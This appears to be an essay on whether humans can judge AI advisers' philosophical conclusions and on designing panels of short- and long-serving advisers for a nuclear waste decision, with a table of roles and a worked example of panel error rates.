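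Bentham's Bulldog objects to leaving humans in charge with AI advisers. If the advisers judge better than people, he argues, a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess. But anyone can see who wins a chess game, whereas philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, as he concedes in the follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?* He suggests, among other things, asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans. But philosophers' judgments can be unreliable too, since the order of two examples can change what they say about a runaway boxcar. In a Forethought podcast episode, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people could recognise superhuman philosophy, and Moorhouse was sceptical that AI systems could evaluate themselves well enough.

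The proposal's weakest point is that people would have to decide when the machines were ready, using the same poor moral judgement that the proposal is meant to make up for.

### Who should serve for how long?

A less drastic response to human flaws is to combine people who think briefly with people who think at length. Suppose the government appoints twelve people for two years to advise on the waste store and gives them thousands of short-term helpers.

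| Work | Who does it | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable sub-questions, such as what a reopenable store would cost | People in short episodes | Somebody can tell which questions are separable | The answer depends on something outside the brief |
| Checking an argument step by step | Several people per step, in short episodes | The reasoning is on paper and its flaws show in single steps | Three judgements conflict although every pair is consistent |
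| Fitting the answers together | The twelve | Their judgement improves with time, or at least doesn't get worse | They share a mistake, or defend a view they announced too early |
| Reviewing the conclusion | Fresh panels that meet for a few days | Newcomers can learn enough without adopting the twelve's views | The briefing papers pass on the mistake |

The twelve don't have to divide the question correctly at the start. If they learn in the second year that a cost estimate assumed the wrong kind of rock, they can send the estimate out again. Turkomatic's results improved when the person requesting the work could step in like this. But spending two years with lobbyists and each other could corrupt the twelve's values.

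The fresh panels are supposed to guard against that, but how well they do so depends a lot on who briefs them. If the twelve write the briefing papers, the panels will probably see the question as the twelve do. The organisers could give one panel the evidence without the conclusion and let critics brief another.

Even a well-briefed panel will often object to a good conclusion because it has missed something that takes months to learn. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the twelve have reached a bad conclusion, and that a panel objects to 70 per cent of bad conclusions and 30 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 conclusions, it would object to 14 bad ones and 24 good ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken. If the government acted only if three independent panels all objected, the panels would be right about three times in four when they did, but about two-thirds of the bad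 conclusions would get through.

An objection should therefore reopen the question without overturning the answer, and the panel should have to explain what is wrong with the answer. One awkward case, such as the bomb in the nursery, would be more useful than a vote of 15 to 9. The twelve would have to answer it in writing, and another panel could judge whether they had.

If the disagreement continues, the government can build a store that later generations can reopen. Such a store would cost more, and somebody would have to guard it for centuries. Building it also isn't neutral between the two sides, because people alive now would pay for it.
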